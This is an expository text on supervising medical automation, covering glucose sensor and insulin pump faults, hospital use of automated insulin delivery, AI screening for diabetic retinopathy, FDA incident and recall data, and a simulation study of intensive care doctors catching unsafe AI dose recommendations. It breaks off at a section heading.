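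The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* reported 860 serious injuries as of 7 January 2026, while the number of deaths remained at seven. In February the agency classified the recall as its most serious type.

Estimating a risk from these reports is hard. The 3 million figure counts US sensors, but most of the reports came from other countries. The 57 US reports amount to about one for every 26,000 US sensors already used or expired, but the true rate is probably higher because people do not report every event. The totals also do not show how many of the people harmed had a pump acting on the readings. The FDA explains the danger in terms of people's own decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin, but a connected pump can also wrongly withhold insulin while the wearer sleeps. Some pumps use these sensors, and wearers with a connected pump had to look in its manual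 to find the sensor's serial number.

Abbott told users to check their serial numbers online, stop using any affected sensor immediately and order a free replacement. It also told them to rely on a blood glucose meter when a reading did not match their symptoms or expectations. This advice is sensible for someone who is awake and knows what to expect, but a blood glucose of 14 mmol/L may cause only thirst, which a sedated patient cannot report.

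An endocrinologist quoted by WTOP tells patients to confirm low readings with a finger-prick and to compare readings with how they feel. A rule about low readings would not have helped the man in the example, since 5 is a normal reading. Routine finger-pricks at set times would be more likely to catch the fault, but would take away some of the convenience that the sensor is meant to provide.

Abbott's *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION* says, however, that the company learned of the problem from users who reported incorrect low readings. The people supervising the device helped find a fault that it had not reported, although some wearers had already been harmed.

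### When the insulin never arrives

In the second invented example, the sensor is accurate and the fault is in the line. A woman's cannula has kinked and blocked at the tip, and insulin is leaking back along the outside of the cannula onto her skin. A complete blockage would raise the pressure in the tubing until the pump's alarm sounded, although this can take hours at a low delivery rate. Here the leak relieves the pressure, so the alarm doesn't sound.

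| Time | Glucose (mmol/L) | Rate the pump sets (units an hour) | Insulin logged since 22:00 (units) | Insulin absorbed (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | 8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 00:00 | 11 | 2.0 | 2 | 0 |
| 02:00 | 15 | 3.0 | 6 | 0 |
| 04:00 | 19 | 3.0 | 12 | 0 |

The pump responds to the rise by increasing the insulin rate to its maximum of 3 units an hour. By 4:00 it has logged 12 units, six of which are her normal background dose for six hours. If one unit lowers her glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, the other six should eventually lower it by about 15 mmol/L. Instead, her glucose has risen by 11 mmol/L. The time insulin takes to work cannot explain a difference that large.

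A finger-prick reads 19 mmol/L, the same as the sensor. This confirms that the high glucose is real, but someone who has learned only to distrust the sensor might wrongly conclude that the whole system is working. Her ketones are 2.0 mmol/L, when below 0.6 is normal. A large meal could explain the glucose, but high ketones as well suggest that she is short of insulin, although the log records plenty delivered. The cause is a leak at the infusion site, where the dressing is wet and smells of insulin.

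She should take her correction dose by injection, since the same line might fail again, and then replace the tubing and cannula. Even after the repair, her pump may give too little insulin, because it uses its log to calculate how much insulin is still working and subtracts that amount from any new dose. Some of the 12 units may also have reached her, in which case a full correction could make her glucose too low several hours later. She therefore needs to test glucose and ketones repeatedly until both are falling safely.

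| Check | Sensor reads falsely low | Insulin does not reach the body |
|---|---|---|
| Finger-prick | Reveals the fault | Agrees with the sensor, so the high glucose is real |
| Ketones | Normal at first; high if the pump withholds insulin for long enough | High despite a log full of insulin, which points to the line |
| Inspection | May show a loose sensor, but often nothing | May show wetness, a smell of insulin or a kink |
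| Pump's log | Steady glucose and little insulin, which looks like good control | Glucose and insulin rising together |

### Leaks in real pods

Two recalls in 2026 show that how useful inspection is depends on where the leak is. In the first, some Omnipod 5 pods had a small tear in the tubing inside the pod. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* warns that insulin may leak inside the pod without any alarm, and that glucose may not respond as expected to additional insulin. Insulet had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths by 17 April. The company wrote to customers in March, then in April added more lots and clarified that users might not be able to detect the defect.

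The second recall concerned a tear just above the skin. Insulet said users might notice wetness or smell insulin, although the leak could go unnoticed. The recall covered about 7 million pods, with 24 reports of serious events and no deaths.

When a pod leaks internally, the skin can be dry and the pod can look normal, so rising glucose and ketones are the wearer's only signs of the leak. Changing the pod may not help if the next one comes from the same faulty lot, and the FDA notes that using several affected pods in a row increases the risk. A nurse who has changed a pod therefore still has to check that glucose starts to fall.

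A continuous ketone reading could give an earlier warning. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) authorised Libre Duo, the first wearable sensor to measure glucose and ketones together. It can send an alert when ketones reach a worrying level, even if the wearer has not tested for them. The agency says users should interpret ketones alongside glucose and symptoms, but this could cause confusion in the first example, where a ketone alert next to a glucose reading of 5 might look like the harmless effect of a missed meal.

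### The cost of false alarms and exits

More sensitive alarms would catch more blocked lines, but false alarms can also injure people. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a report on an FDA notice, describes a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps that falsely detected blockages. After each false alarm, the pump suspended insulin until the wearer acknowledged the alarm and restarted treatment, so someone who slept through it would go without insulin, much as in a real blockage. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026.

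In a separate notice about Mobi pumps, the FDA describes software that could wrongly detect a motor fault. Users were to switch to a backup method of delivering insulin, which they can do only if they carry insulin and a pen or syringe. A ward needs the same supplies, and staff who know the dose.

False alarms also make real ones easier to ignore. Suppose a pump wearer has a real blockage once every 50 days and a false alarm once a week. Even if the pump detects every real blockage, only about one alarm in eight is genuine. The wearer has good reason to silence the alarm and go back to sleep, but doing so every time would mean ignoring a real blockage about once every seven weeks.

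Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, an early automated system that reached the US market in 2017, often left automatic mode, for example when glucose stayed high for too long or the wearer had not entered a finger-prick result. Some wearers grew tired of responding to these exits and stopped using automatic mode altogether. The designers intended each exit as a precaution, but people who gave up on automatic mode also lost its protection on ordinary nights.

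Manufacturers have since tried to make exits rarer. The podcast *2026 Technology Updates and American Diabetes Association Standards of Care* discusses an Omnipod 5 update planned for 2026 that should greatly reduce safety exits, and argues that too many of them can make glucose control worse. A podcast is weak evidence, but the Tandem injuries also support this claim.

If the pump leaves automatic control because it has lost the sensor signal, it can continue at a preset background rate, so missing the alarm for a few hours usually does limited harm. The same delay could lead to ketoacidosis if the pump has detected a possible blockage, because it then stops delivering insulin. Errors can also occur when automatic control resumes. One FDA recall record describes Tandem software that incorrectly estimated the glucose trend around a gap in sensor data if the reading was above about 14 mmol/L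 at either end of the gap. The pump could then give too much or too little insulin.

### What changes in hospital

The pump's settings suit the wearer's usual meals, activity and insulin needs at home. Illness and hospital treatment can change all of these within a day, and can also affect the sensor or the cannula.

When circulation is poor, as in shock, less blood reaches the skin, so the sensor reading can drift away from blood glucose and the body absorbs insulin from under the skin more slowly. The pump may respond to a wrong reading with a dose that has little effect for hours and then acts all at once when circulation recovers. Giving insulin intravenously and measuring glucose in blood samples avoids both problems.

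Steroids can raise the need for insulin beyond what the pump can deliver within its limits. The greater danger may come when the steroid course ends, if someone has raised the settings by hand and forgets to change them back.

Fasting reduces the need for insulin but does not remove it. *Preparing to Meet the Needs of a Growing Older Adult Population*, a review of type 1 diabetes in older people, calls background insulin essential even when a patient is not allowed to eat or drink before a procedure. A nurse who disconnects the pump because breakfast is cancelled could cause ketoacidosis. The opposite mistake is to cancel a meal after the patient has taken the mealtime dose.

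During surgery, the patient cannot feel symptoms or answer an alarm, and may be lying on the sensor. The American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards advise keeping blood glucose between 100 and 180 mg/dL (5.6 to 10 mmol/L) around the time of an operation (Guideline Central, 2026). The new lowest target planned for Omnipod 5 is 100 mg/dL, the bottom of that range. A target that suits someone at home may therefore leave too little margin during surgery, and the team should consider raising it beforehand.

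*Diabetes and technology*, a review for general physicians, says that insulin pumps can stay on for X-rays, need shielding during CT scans and must come off for MRI. An MRI scan might last 40 minutes, but waiting and the trip back to the ward could leave the patient without insulin for two hours. Somebody has to note when the pump came off and make sure it goes back on.

Some drugs interfere with sensors, and which ones depends on the model, so staff need to check the label. A falsely high reading is a more urgent danger than a falsely low one, because the pump responds with insulin that the patient does not need. Finger-prick meters can also give wrong readings, and *Performance of New Roche Cobas Pulse Glucose Meter Against Potential Interfering Substances* lists high-dose vitamin C, the paracetamol antidote N-acetylcysteine and extreme levels of red blood cells among the causes. If a drug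 shifts the sensor and meter readings in the same direction, the two may agree and both be wrong, so a laboratory blood test is the safer check.

### Evidence from hospital wards

Despite these hazards, automated delivery has done well in ward trials. The largest recent one is AIDING, which compared the Omnipod 5 system with several injections a day. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Inpatients With Dysglycemia (AIDING) Randomized Controlled Trial*, a copy of its registry record, lists 130 participants. All wore glucose sensors, and the trial followed them for up to ten days on general medical and surgical wards.

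ADA Meeting News' *Automated insulin delivery demonstrates efficacy in glycemic management in the hospital* (2026) reports that patients' glucose was between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L 67.7% of the time with the automated system and 40.8% with injections. The burden of severe high-glucose events was lower with the automated system, low-glucose events were about as common in both groups, and nobody developed ketoacidosis. The trial included people on steroids and people with advanced kidney disease, whom researchers often exclude, so its results apply to more hospital patients.

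Part of the advantage may come from the people involved. The study team set the insulin regimen in the automated group, whereas the patients' own doctors and the hospital's diabetes specialists set it in the injection group. Everyone also knew which treatment each patient was getting. However, ward nurses gave the insulin, and the investigators tried to fit the system into the nurses' existing work. That makes AIDING a better guide to ordinary care than a trial in which research staff run the system.

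In the trial, staff checked the sensors twice a day, and alarms sounded if a reading fell below 80 mg/dL (4.4 mmol/L) or stayed above 300 mg/dL (16.7 mmol/L) for an hour. The sensor stuck at 5 mmol/L in the worked example would have triggered neither alarm, so the fault could have lasted up to 12 hours if the checks were evenly spaced. In the blocked line example, glucose would have passed 16.7 mmol/L at about 2:50 and the alarm would have sounded at about 3:50, nearly six hours after the insulin stopped arriving. A nurse who looked at the glucose and insulin trends at midnight could have acted much sooner.

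In *Automated insulin delivery systems in hospitals*, Liarakos, Wilmot and colleagues pooled five ward trials with 300 participants, more than 80% of whom had type 2 diabetes. Their search ended in March 2026, before the AIDING results were presented. Automated delivery increased the share of time that glucose stayed between 5.6 and 10 mmol/L by 24.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20.7 to 28.5), with no increase in low blood sugar. They also found three trials in intensive care, with 142 patients, but could not combine them. Few of the trials reported clinical outcomes, so it is unclear whether better glucose control shortens hospital stays or saves lives.

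Ordinary insulin treatment in hospital is not very safe either. In England and Wales in 2017, almost 10,000 inpatients needed rescue treatment for low blood sugar, and 2,200 developed ketoacidosis, according to audit figures in *A multi‐centre qualitative study of experiences of managing diabetes mellitus among adults*. A ward that takes every patient off automated delivery to avoid its faults exposes them to these risks instead.

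### When to continue and when to stop

*Preparing to Meet the Needs of a Growing Older Adult Population* supports continuing automated delivery in hospital patients who are not critically ill, provided that the hospital has knowledgeable staff. It also notes that the FDA has not approved these systems for hospital use. Continuing automated delivery after admission is therefore outside the approved use, even if the illness is minor. The trials suggest that this can be safe on general wards, but they do not extend the approval.

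The patient often knows the device better than anyone else on the ward, which is a good reason to let an alert patient keep managing it. After an operation, a sedative or a bad night, staff need to reassess whether the patient can still do so. If a patient is confused, sedated or in ketoacidosis and no nurse on duty can run the device, the ward should change to injections or an intravenous infusion. It should do the same if it lacks spare sensors and cannulas, or if the patient's circulation is too poor for the sensor or infusion site to be reliable.

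Because the pump holds only fast-acting insulin, the replacement insulin has to be working before the pump comes off. The review similarly warns that too little overlap when moving from intravenous insulin to injections under the skin can cause ketoacidosis.

The review lists insulin pumps, glucose sensors, carbohydrate counting, and recognising and treating low blood sugar as topics for staff training. Both worked examples end in high blood sugar, which suggests that nurses should also know when to test ketones, how to inspect a cannula site, and how to give a correction without using the pump. *Diabetes and technology* reports that hospitals differ in whether they have procedures for these devices and support from a diabetes team outside working hours. Hospitals writing a procedure can now consult *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose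 monitoring* (Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues, 2026), which also covers pumps and automated systems. The procedure should specify who can authorise an injection, so that a nurse who finds a glucose of 19 at 4:00 can get one approved without a specialist to call.

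## Automated eye screening when the clinic differs from the test conditions

Automated eye screening has no check as quick as the finger-prick test that can verify a glucose sensor's reading. The operator is usually a nurse or an assistant who is not trained to grade photographs of the retina, and no doctor looks at the photographs before the patient gets the result. The operator therefore has to know which patients and photographs the system can handle, and what to do when it returns no result.

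In diabetic retinopathy, diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The vessels can leak or become blocked. The disease can cause blindness, but treatment works best early, when many patients have not noticed any change in their sight. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as guidelines recommend. With automated screening, a primary care clinic can examine people who have missed these examinations when they come in for an ordinary visit.

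### From photograph to referral

*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes AEYE-DS, a current system. Several of the paper's authors work for AEYE Health, which makes it. The operator photographs each eye once and sends both images over the internet to a server, where software first checks whether they are good enough to read. If they aren't, the operator can try again, up to three attempts in all. If those fail, the patient gets eye drops to widen the pupils, and the operator has three more attempts. A patient without usable photographs after six attempts gets no result.

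If the photographs pass, the system reports whether it has detected "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy. This category includes swelling at the centre of the retina, and US guidelines recommend evaluation by an eye specialist at this level. A patient below it should have another examination in a year.

The quality check and the diagnosis are separate steps. In IDx-DR, an older system now called LumineticsCore, one algorithm checks that the photographs show the right area and have adequate focus, colour and exposure. Another looks for signs of diabetic damage, such as bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and combines them into a single result. A sharp photograph of an eye with some other disease can therefore pass the quality check and get a "not detected" result.

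### Patients, cameras and operators

The FDA authorised IDx-DR for people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The trials of AEYE-DS enrolled the same group, but excluded people with floaters, blurred vision or sight loss that glasses could not correct. They also excluded pregnant women and anyone who had had retinal surgery, laser treatment or injections into the eye.

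The software cannot identify most of these people from a photograph, so the operator has to ask. A man with new floaters may be bleeding inside the eye and should see a specialist whatever the software reports. If nobody asks him about symptoms, a "not detected" result could delay that visit by a year.

The system's design limits also include the camera. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues tested AEYE-DS with one desktop and one handheld model. When the maker of IDx-DR paired its software with a handheld camera, it ran a new trial at eight primary care sites. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, this camera takes one photograph of each eye instead of two, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. A clinic that replaces its camera with an untested model has no evidence that the published accuracy still applies, even if the software accepts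 the photographs.

Operators need little training. Staff in the IDx-DR trial had four hours of it. AEYE-DS operators with no experience of retinal photography had a single standardised session on taking photographs, improving poor ones and submitting them. After a one-hour break, about 15 operators per camera carried out the whole procedure while researchers watched. This shows that people can follow the instructions soon after training, but not whether they will remember them three months later in a busy clinic.

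### The trial of IDx-DR

The trial that led the FDA to authorise IDx's eye-screening software in 2018 enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. Existing staff took the photographs for the software. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs and a scan of the retina's thickness, which a specialist reading centre graded. IDx employed some of the researchers.

The software gave a result for 819 (96.1%) of the 852 participants with a completed expert grading. Among those 819, it detected 87.2% of people with the disease (sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of people without it (specificity). The sensitivity and specificity are statistically adjusted, so they differ slightly from the raw counts.

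| Software's result | More than mild disease | No disease or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |
| No result because of poor image quality | 10 | 23 |

The 25 missed cases were mostly less advanced. The software identified all 16 people with the most severe form, in which fragile new blood vessels grow. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists detected 33% to 73% of cases by examining eyes directly, judged against the same standard. Missing one case in eight may therefore be an improvement, especially for people who would otherwise have no examination.

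In a laboratory test, an almost identical version had detected 97% of cases. One reason for the difference is that the laboratory graders saw only the photographs the software analyzed, whereas the trial's experts also saw parts of the retina outside those photographs. Another is that clinic staff took poorer photographs than experienced photographers do.

The sensitivity figure leaves out the 33 people who got no result. If the clinic refers all of them, the ten who have the disease reach a specialist, and the screening process finds 183 of 208 cases, or 88%. If the clinic sends them home without follow-up, the process finds 173, or 83%.

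The newer system, AEYE-DS, did better in its own trials than IDx-DR. Sensitivity was 92% to 93%, specificity was 89% to 94%, and fewer than 1% of patients got no result. But the main trial included only 57 people with the disease, and the system missed four of them, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 83% to 97%. That overlaps with the interval for IDx-DR, and the two systems were tested on different groups, so the figures don't prove that AEYE-DS is better.

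### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and its health ministry wanted to screen 60% of those patients for retinopathy each year. Google had a system that could identify retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied what happened when nurses used the system in 11 clinics. They visited regularly over eight months, watching screenings and interviewing nurses.

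Before the system arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the photographs to a specialist elsewhere. They often emailed several weeks' worth of normal-looking photographs at once, then waited another week or two for an answer. Most nurses were comfortable judging whether an eye had retinopathy, but not how severe it was. One told Beede and colleagues, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it." The system was supposed to give a result in less than ten minutes.

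Nurses in the clinics screened dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, which left some photographs blurred or partly dark. The developers had trained the model on high-quality photographs and set it to reject any below a quality threshold. According to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs taken in the clinics.

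Under the study's original rules, a patient whose photographs failed the quality check had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean losing a day's work and finding transport. Nurses were frustrated when they thought the rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs. Editing cannot recover missing detail as a retake can, so a brightened photograph might pass the quality check while still hiding the damage the software needs to detect.

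Slow internet connections also caused delays because the software ran on a remote server. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic could screen only ten people in the first two hours. A slow connection puts pressure on the operator to rush the next photograph, though it does not make a result wrong. AEYE-DS also needs a connection to a server, so a clinic should test its internet connection before it books patients.

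The researchers changed the rules during the study so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs alongside the patient's medical records before anyone made a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients a journey, but it took up the time of specialists whose workload the software was supposed to reduce.

The system also let nurses identify a positive result at once and refer the patient sooner. One nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own. Several hoped that the system would support their judgement, because doctors tended to dismiss what they reported. But if doctors don't believe nurses' own reports, they are also unlikely to believe a nurse who thinks the software is wrong, which makes supervision harder.

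### What researchers have reported since

A larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The software was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening retinopathy. But regional specialists also read every photograph as a safety measure, so the study doesn't show how safe the software would be without that check. About 32% of patients needed a referral, for reasons including retinopathy, poor eyesight and unusable photographs.

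Google Research says its screening model has provided more than a million screenings with partners in India, Thailand and Australia. That suggests clinics can overcome the practical problems, but the total does not show how often the software rejected photographs or what happened to patients when it did.

A recent pilot in New Zealand had similar problems. Dobson, Jin and Whittaker (2026), in *Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand*, describe a plan to screen Pacific communities in seven primary care practices. Lay health workers took the photographs with mobile cameras, and software was to help grade them. The software could only use exact photographs, so some patients might have to come back. The workers needed several weeks of on-site support, more than the team had planned, before they felt confident telling patients how to position themselves.

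The New Zealand team also found problems that better photography would not solve. Retinal colour varies between people, which affected how well the software suited the patients the pilot was meant to help, even though one of the tools had been developed with New Zealand data. The country also grades retinopathy on its own scale, which doesn't match the US and UK standards behind most commercial systems, so a correct result on one scale could lead to the wrong follow-up on another. The article is the project team's own account and gives no error rates, but it shows that these problems were not limited to the Thai study.

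### When the software refuses and when it is wrong

When the device refuses to give a result, the operator knows that something is wrong. The clinic can also see how often this happens and that patients have to travel or wait because of it. But the operator cannot distinguish a wrong "not detected" result from a correct one by looking at it.

Lowering the image-quality threshold can cause missed cases, though frequent refusals make it tempting. In an invented example, a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, and the software refuses to assess 200 people, including 20 with the disease. Referring all 200 means 200 journeys and no missed cases in that group. Now suppose the maker lowers the threshold so that the software gives a result for all 200, and on these poor photographs it detects 60% of cases and wrongly flags 20% of healthy people. Only 48 people have to travel,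 but eight people with the disease go home believing they are fine.

Specialist review of the 200 photographs, as in Thailand, is a better compromise where specialists have time. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* also mentions training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases. That is riskier, because nurses vary in how well they can read these photographs, and a dark area can hide damage from a nurse as easily as from software. In the IDx-DR trial, ten of the 33 people without a result had the disease, about the same proportion as among everyone else, so an operator should not assume that a patient with a poor photograph is probably healthy.

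In their trials, IDx-DR gave no result for 4% of patients and AEYE-DS for fewer than 1%, after retakes and eye drops. The Thai figure counts photographs, not patients, so it is not strictly comparable. But a clinic where one patient in five gets no result is working in conditions that the trials did not reproduce, and should check its lighting, camera and training before attributing the refusals to the threshold.

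Refusing to give a result does not protect patients who have a disease the system was not built to find. In the IDx-DR trial, experts noted an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 participants, and the software did not flag six of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of those six would have had some form of glaucoma, which can cause permanent blindness. The software also did not flag 13 of 26 people with deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration, another cause of sight loss. The researchers did not design the trial to measure this, and they warn against reading much into such small numbers.

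Nothing malfunctioned in these cases. The photographs were good enough, and "more than mild diabetic retinopathy not detected" may have been correct for each patient. The mistake happens when a doctor or patient takes that result to mean "healthy eyes". An eye specialist looking for retinopathy might also have noticed the optic cup, and a patient who replaces a full examination with automated screening loses that chance. The operator can reduce the risk by telling patients which disease the system screens for, and that a clear result is no reason to cancel an eye appointment or ignore a change in vision.

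Developers can add software that detects unfamiliar input, but a check for focus and exposure does not detect it. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, Abramoff, Tobey and Char define autonomous AI partly by its creator's acceptance of medical liability. That liability may help a patient after a wrong reading, but it does not alert anyone to a missed glaucoma.

### What incident reports leave out

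Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain problems with medical devices to the FDA, which keeps the reports in a public database called MAUDE. The reports cover deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about devices that use AI or machine learning. More than 98% of these reports concerned fewer than five devices, and most involved either a machine that identifies microbes or a blood glucose meter that works with a phone.

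About 91% of the reports were labeled as malfunctions, but this label is often misleading. One glucose meter user had inserted an expired test strip, which gave the device bad data. In another case, a heart scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment, and the manufacturer traced the error to its own analyst, not the software. Both reports classified as deaths involved glucose meter users whose deaths, according to the reports, had no known connection to the meter.

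Babic and colleagues cite an earlier study of reports from 2015 to 2021, which found that user errors and how people used the devices were particularly likely to cause harm. That fits the Thai experience, where the conditions around the software caused most of the problems. But the database is poorly suited to investigating such causes, because none of the 943 reports included the location of the event, and 73% did not indicate whether the person reporting it was a health professional.

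Most of what went wrong in the Thai clinics would not appear in the database. A rejected photograph is not a malfunction, because the software is designed to reject some photographs. A missed case of retinopathy may not count as one either, because the system is known to miss some cases. Babic and colleagues make a similar point about probabilities. If a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have, it is clearly unreliable, but no single patient's report would show that. Doctors who find a device useless may also stop using it without reporting it.

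As with the Abbott glucose sensors, the reports cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because the database has no reliable count of failures or of uses. A device may have many reports because it is dangerous, because it is widely used or because its manufacturer reports problems conscientiously. Serious faults may also appear in only a few reports. One remote monitoring system had just two, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts. Published counts of the reports also differ. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 for 36 devices, about half the total that Babic and colleagues found.

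### What recalls add

Recalls are easier to count because each one is a formal action. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), typically about 15 months after authorisation. The researchers also searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries for problems with each device.

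The most common problem among the 43 recalled devices was that people had not used the device as the manufacturer expected. This use problem affected 12 devices, compared with 11 for software operation and 10 for wrong or unexpected output. Devices with a reported use problem had about 3.3 times the risk of recall at any given time, but the uncertainty interval is 0.97 to 10.7, so there may be no real difference. The clearest association was for devices that combined software and hardware, which had about 4.5 times the risk of software alone.

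Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one. Studies may catch problems before sale, or companies that pay for studies may be more careful in other ways. These data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Ren and colleagues found no earlier or later problem in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Their search relied on device and manufacturer names and may have missed some problems. Even so, a hospital that finds nothing in the databases has learned little about whether its device is safe.

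Researchers in a trial can measure a failure rate because they examine every patient with a better test, including those the software has cleared. A clinic can do a smaller version of this by asking a specialist to reread a random sample of its "not detected" photographs. The sample has to be fairly large because few of these patients are likely to have the disease. In the main AEYE-DS trial, about 1.1% of people with that result had it. At that rate, a specialist who rereads 100 cases has about a one in three chance of finding no missed cases, and one who rereads 300 has about a 4% chance. The specialist can also note signs of glaucoma and other diseases, but will still miss any damage outside the photographed area.

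## Can intensive care doctors spot an unsafe AI recommendation? A simulation study

An eye clinic can look for missed cases by asking a specialist to reread old photographs, but in intensive care someone has to recognise a dangerous dose before it harms the patient. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors can do this, using 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward at Imperial College London. The doctors were shown dose recommendations, a third of which were deliberately unsafe.

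The simulated patients had sepsis, which can make blood pressure fall dangerously low. Doctors treat this with fluids and vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline that narrow the blood vessels. Far too much or too little of either can kill, but nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient. A doctor can therefore only judge whether a recommended dose is reasonable.

### Six patients each

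Each doctor saw six patients. The room had a mannequin to examine, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a handover note, and a researcher played the bedside nurse. After assessing the patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour and said whether they wanted a senior doctor's opinion. A screen then showed the AI's recommendation. The doctor answered the same questions again, and also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were going to give it automatically. This last question separates doses the doctor considered harmful from doses they merely disagreed with.

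The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, without using an AI. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, with "unsafe" defined as an extreme overdose or underdose. One unsafe recommendation was to increase the vasopressor dramatically in a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. A companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), reports that doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.

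The researchers always made the first recommendation safe, to establish some trust. They told the doctors that the system had performed well on past patients' records but that nobody had yet evaluated it prospectively.

### How many unsafe doses the doctors stopped

The experiment had 228 trials, 76 of them with an unsafe recommendation. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 95% confidence interval for the 83% figure is 75% to 91%, but this is probably too narrow because it assumes the 76 trials were independent, when each doctor contributed two of them.

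Doctors stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe doses (83%). In seven more trials they did not stop the dose but asked for a senior opinion, and in six they did neither. Festor and colleagues include the seven in their headline figure of 92%, reasoning that a senior would most likely have rejected the dose. That is reasonable for advice, which has no effect until somebody acts on it. But an autonomous pump would keep giving the dose while the senior was on the way, so 83% is the better guide to supervision.

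Doctors also wanted a senior opinion in 40% of trials before they saw any recommendation. This rose to 57% after an unsafe recommendation and fell to 36% after a safe one. Unsafe advice prompted more requests for help, but some of the seven doctors would probably have asked anyway.

Experience made little difference to how often doctors stopped unsafe doses. Those with less than five years in intensive care stopped 79% and more senior doctors stopped 83%, a gap that could be due to chance. (These two figures cannot average to the reported 83% overall, so one of the published percentages must be slightly off.) The junior doctors asked for a second opinion much more often, in 70% of trials compared with 28%. A junior doctor with nobody to ask at night would not have that protection.

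Doctors stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, but these decisions were not necessarily mistakes. Intensive care doctors disagree widely about these doses even when they have the same information. Among the 19 doctors in the companion paper, the first choice of fluid rate differed from the group's average by a mean of 217 ml an hour. A doctor who strongly favours less fluid may consider a colleague's ordinary dose unsafe.

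The recommendations also influenced what doctors prescribed. They changed their own dose in 46% of trials after seeing the screen. Festor and colleagues measured the influence of the advice as a fraction of the gap between the doctor's first choice and the recommendation:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

If a doctor first chooses a dose of 0.2, sees a recommendation of 0.6 and settles on 0.3, the influence is 0.25. Safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly in their influence. A doctor can therefore refuse to let a machine give a dangerous dose and still prescribe a dose closer to it than they first intended. However, the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion.

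### Where they looked

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable recordings for 19 of the 38. Once the recommendation appeared, these doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 700 times when the advice was safe and 960 times, or 37% more, when it was unsafe. Nearly all the extra looks went to the recommendation itself. Doctors did not look significantly more at the explanations beside it, the chart, the monitor or the patient.

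The screen gave four explanations for each recommendation: how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives, the predicted effect on the risk of death, the five pieces of patient data that counted most, and the three past cases with the most influence. In theory, a doctor who sees a strange dose can read the explanations, find the flaw and reject the advice.

This experiment is a weak test of that theory. Each explanation drew an average of 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, and Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few doctors to tell whether the difference was real. They also used identical explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so doctors could not use the wording to tell which version they were seeing. A real system that recommended an extreme dose might produce an odd-looking explanation.

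Nagendran and colleagues describe another experiment, in which advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, whether or not the explanation was good. Doctors' opinions are not a reliable test of whether explanations help. The doctors at Imperial rated them 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but a doctor's rating of an explanation was unrelated to how much that doctor had looked at it. Explanations may help more if users can check them against the original evidence, and *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) reports some support for this in chest X-ray reading.

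It is less worrying that doctors did not look back at the patient, because they had finished their assessment minutes earlier and an extreme dose is recognisable without a second look. A nurse returning to an automated pump after two hours has no such recent assessment to rely on, and would need to look at the patient.

### A nurse who argues back

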